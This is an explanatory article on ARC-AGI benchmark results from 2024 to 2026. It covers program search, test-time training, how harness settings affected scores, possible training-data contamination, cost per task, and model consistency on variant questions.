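| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% |
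| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with the standard setup, 99.9% with a provider adapter |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% with the standard setup, 100% with a provider adapter |

EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the December results. Faisal adds that Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard setup, at 81.2%. In that setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median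 tested person on 96% of levels.

Larger models and more training text did little by themselves to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that language models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Scores jumped with o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the change to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts to a task while working on it. This is strong evidence that the earlier failures came from how engineers built and used the models, not from a limit on what machines can do.

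### How systems find the rule

The examples in each ARC puzzle provide a partial check, because a candidate rule must reproduce their outputs. One method is to write many short programs, run them on the example inputs and keep those that give the right outputs. The winner of the 2020 competition did this by brute force, combining hand-written operations. For the made-up puzzle, a suitable program would find the shapes, count them and copy the colour of the largest. A program for the "half the largest shape" rule would also pass, so the system still needs a way to rank the programs that pass, such as preferring shorter ones. It could also submit both answers, since the test allows two attempts.

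In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger searched for programs without using a neural network. Their system solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Many newer systems use language models to write the programs, which replaces much of the blind search with informed guesses.

Another method, test-time training, adjusts a network's weights on the puzzle's own examples before it answers. The winners in 2024 and 2025 both relied on it. Chollet and colleagues describe an extreme version, CompressARC, which has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights for every puzzle. It trains on that puzzle alone, searching for the shortest description of it, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. Its success therefore comes from a preference for short descriptions and the symmetries in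 its architecture, rather than from practice on other puzzles.

Games take many moves, so a system also needs to store what it has found out. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that combines programs with written notes. It uses a language model with 176 billion parameters and runs without internet access. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately. Each agent is a session of the model that can run code. A further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

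In ARC-AGI-3, an agent guesses a rule of the game and tests it with a few moves. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can still read when the history grows too long for the model to take in at once. The model's weights do not change during a game, so whatever the agent learns about that game is in its text and files.

This system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competitions' public leaderboards. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. One choice was to use weights trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, for one selected entry in each competition.

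ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra also wrote a game's mechanics as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Explicit rules like these can be exact in Rocha and colleagues' sense.

### What two settings changed

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and it gradually lost the record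 of what it had tried.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the amount of output text fell to about one sixth of what it had been. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

Other teams changed more than the settings. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that states a prediction with every batch of moves, so that each batch tests its understanding of the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. All the scores in the table come from GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

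| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent, with predictions and a memory | 85.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues' harness, with a program of the rules | 95.35% |

The last score partly reflects second attempts, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result. Even so, the same model can fail almost completely or score nearly perfectly depending on the software around it. A low score therefore shows a weakness in the model only if the setup has been ruled out as the cause. Firestone similarly argued that a test's constraints can hide what a system knows.

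A high score can overstate a model's ability, because the people who write a harness may build their own understanding of the games into it. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that only the private games can show whether its tools work in general or have adapted to the public ones.

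OpenAI's two settings are less open to this objection because they contain nothing about the games. In comments quoted by The Decoder, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but noted "a potential parity issue" when companies use different ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on unpublished games, using an adapter that does much the same as OpenAI's settings. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on easier games with those settings, so the newer model must also have contributed a great deal.

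### Whether the rules were really new

A system can solve an ARC puzzle without much learning if it has practised on enough similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of rule in the test.

Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, intentionally or not. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but not that the data included the rule for that puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell how much the familiarity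 helped.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compares seven systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and finds that they lost between 23% and 77% of their score on the second version. Harder puzzles explain part of the drop, since people's average accuracy also fell from 76% to 60%, a relative loss of 21%. The system with the smallest loss did little worse than people by this measure, but the others lost much more, as one would expect if their skill was fitted to the first version.

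ARC-AGI-3 is designed to make practice less useful. Most mechanics in the private games do not occur in the public ones. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both at no more than half the length of two separate programs. Commercial models play some of the private games through their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The competition uses a different set of games, and its entries run offline. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, so leaked games cannot explain most of the progress. Practice on similar home-made games could still explain some of it.

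The concepts behind the rules are not new. Chollet and colleagues designed the public training puzzles to cover all the Core Knowledge that the tests require. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde likewise says that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set also occurs in the training set. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles, and it solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

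A new ARC rule is a new combination of familiar parts, as the zebra was for a system that already had classifiers for stripes and hooves. People also solve the puzzles by combining familiar parts, so this does not make the machines' success less real. By Chollet's ranking, that success looks more like broad than extreme generalisation, because all the tasks share a format and basic concepts. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will aim at tasks that require new ideas.

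Cost matters because Chollet defined intelligence by efficiency. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or no more than about $21 per game. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget for competition entries of $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, so heavy spending during the test does not explain Chen's 91.25%.

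None of these figures includes the cost of training or the experience a system gained from it. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in a game, but Chollet's definition also includes everything the system learned beforehand. GPT-6 Astra's low action count therefore does not show that it is more efficient than people by that definition.

### Right once and right every time

Someone who has learned a rule should be able to apply it again. An ARC puzzle usually requires only one or two outputs, so a right answer is limited evidence that the solver can do so. *PotARCin* (2026) raises this problem for ARC-AGI-1 and asks whether a system that infers a puzzle's rule can reuse it in closely related cases.

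*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three variants with the same logic but different names, layouts or other details. At least three of four people had solved each original, and at least one earlier model had failed each question. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

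The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families. Gemini 4 Hydrogen was right on 92.5% of single tries and got all 16 answers right for 68.9% of families.

One error fails a whole family, so some drop is inevitable. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and if its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families. It passed 92.4% because it failed a few particular questions almost every time and answered nearly all the others correctly. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question. A model that lacked the skill would tend to fail the variants too, so these failures suggest that the models had the skill but could not apply it to every case.

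People also make mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but Kelly and colleagues did not test them on the variants, so the exam cannot show whether people are more consistent than the best models. It is also a weak test of learning new rules, because only 16 of its questions require inferring a rule from examples, and 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture.

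A less common type of error, found in about 8% of wrong answers, is more directly relevant to new rules. The model accepted a false premise, or it solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. The models had enough information to answer correctly, but they relied more on what they had learned from the original.
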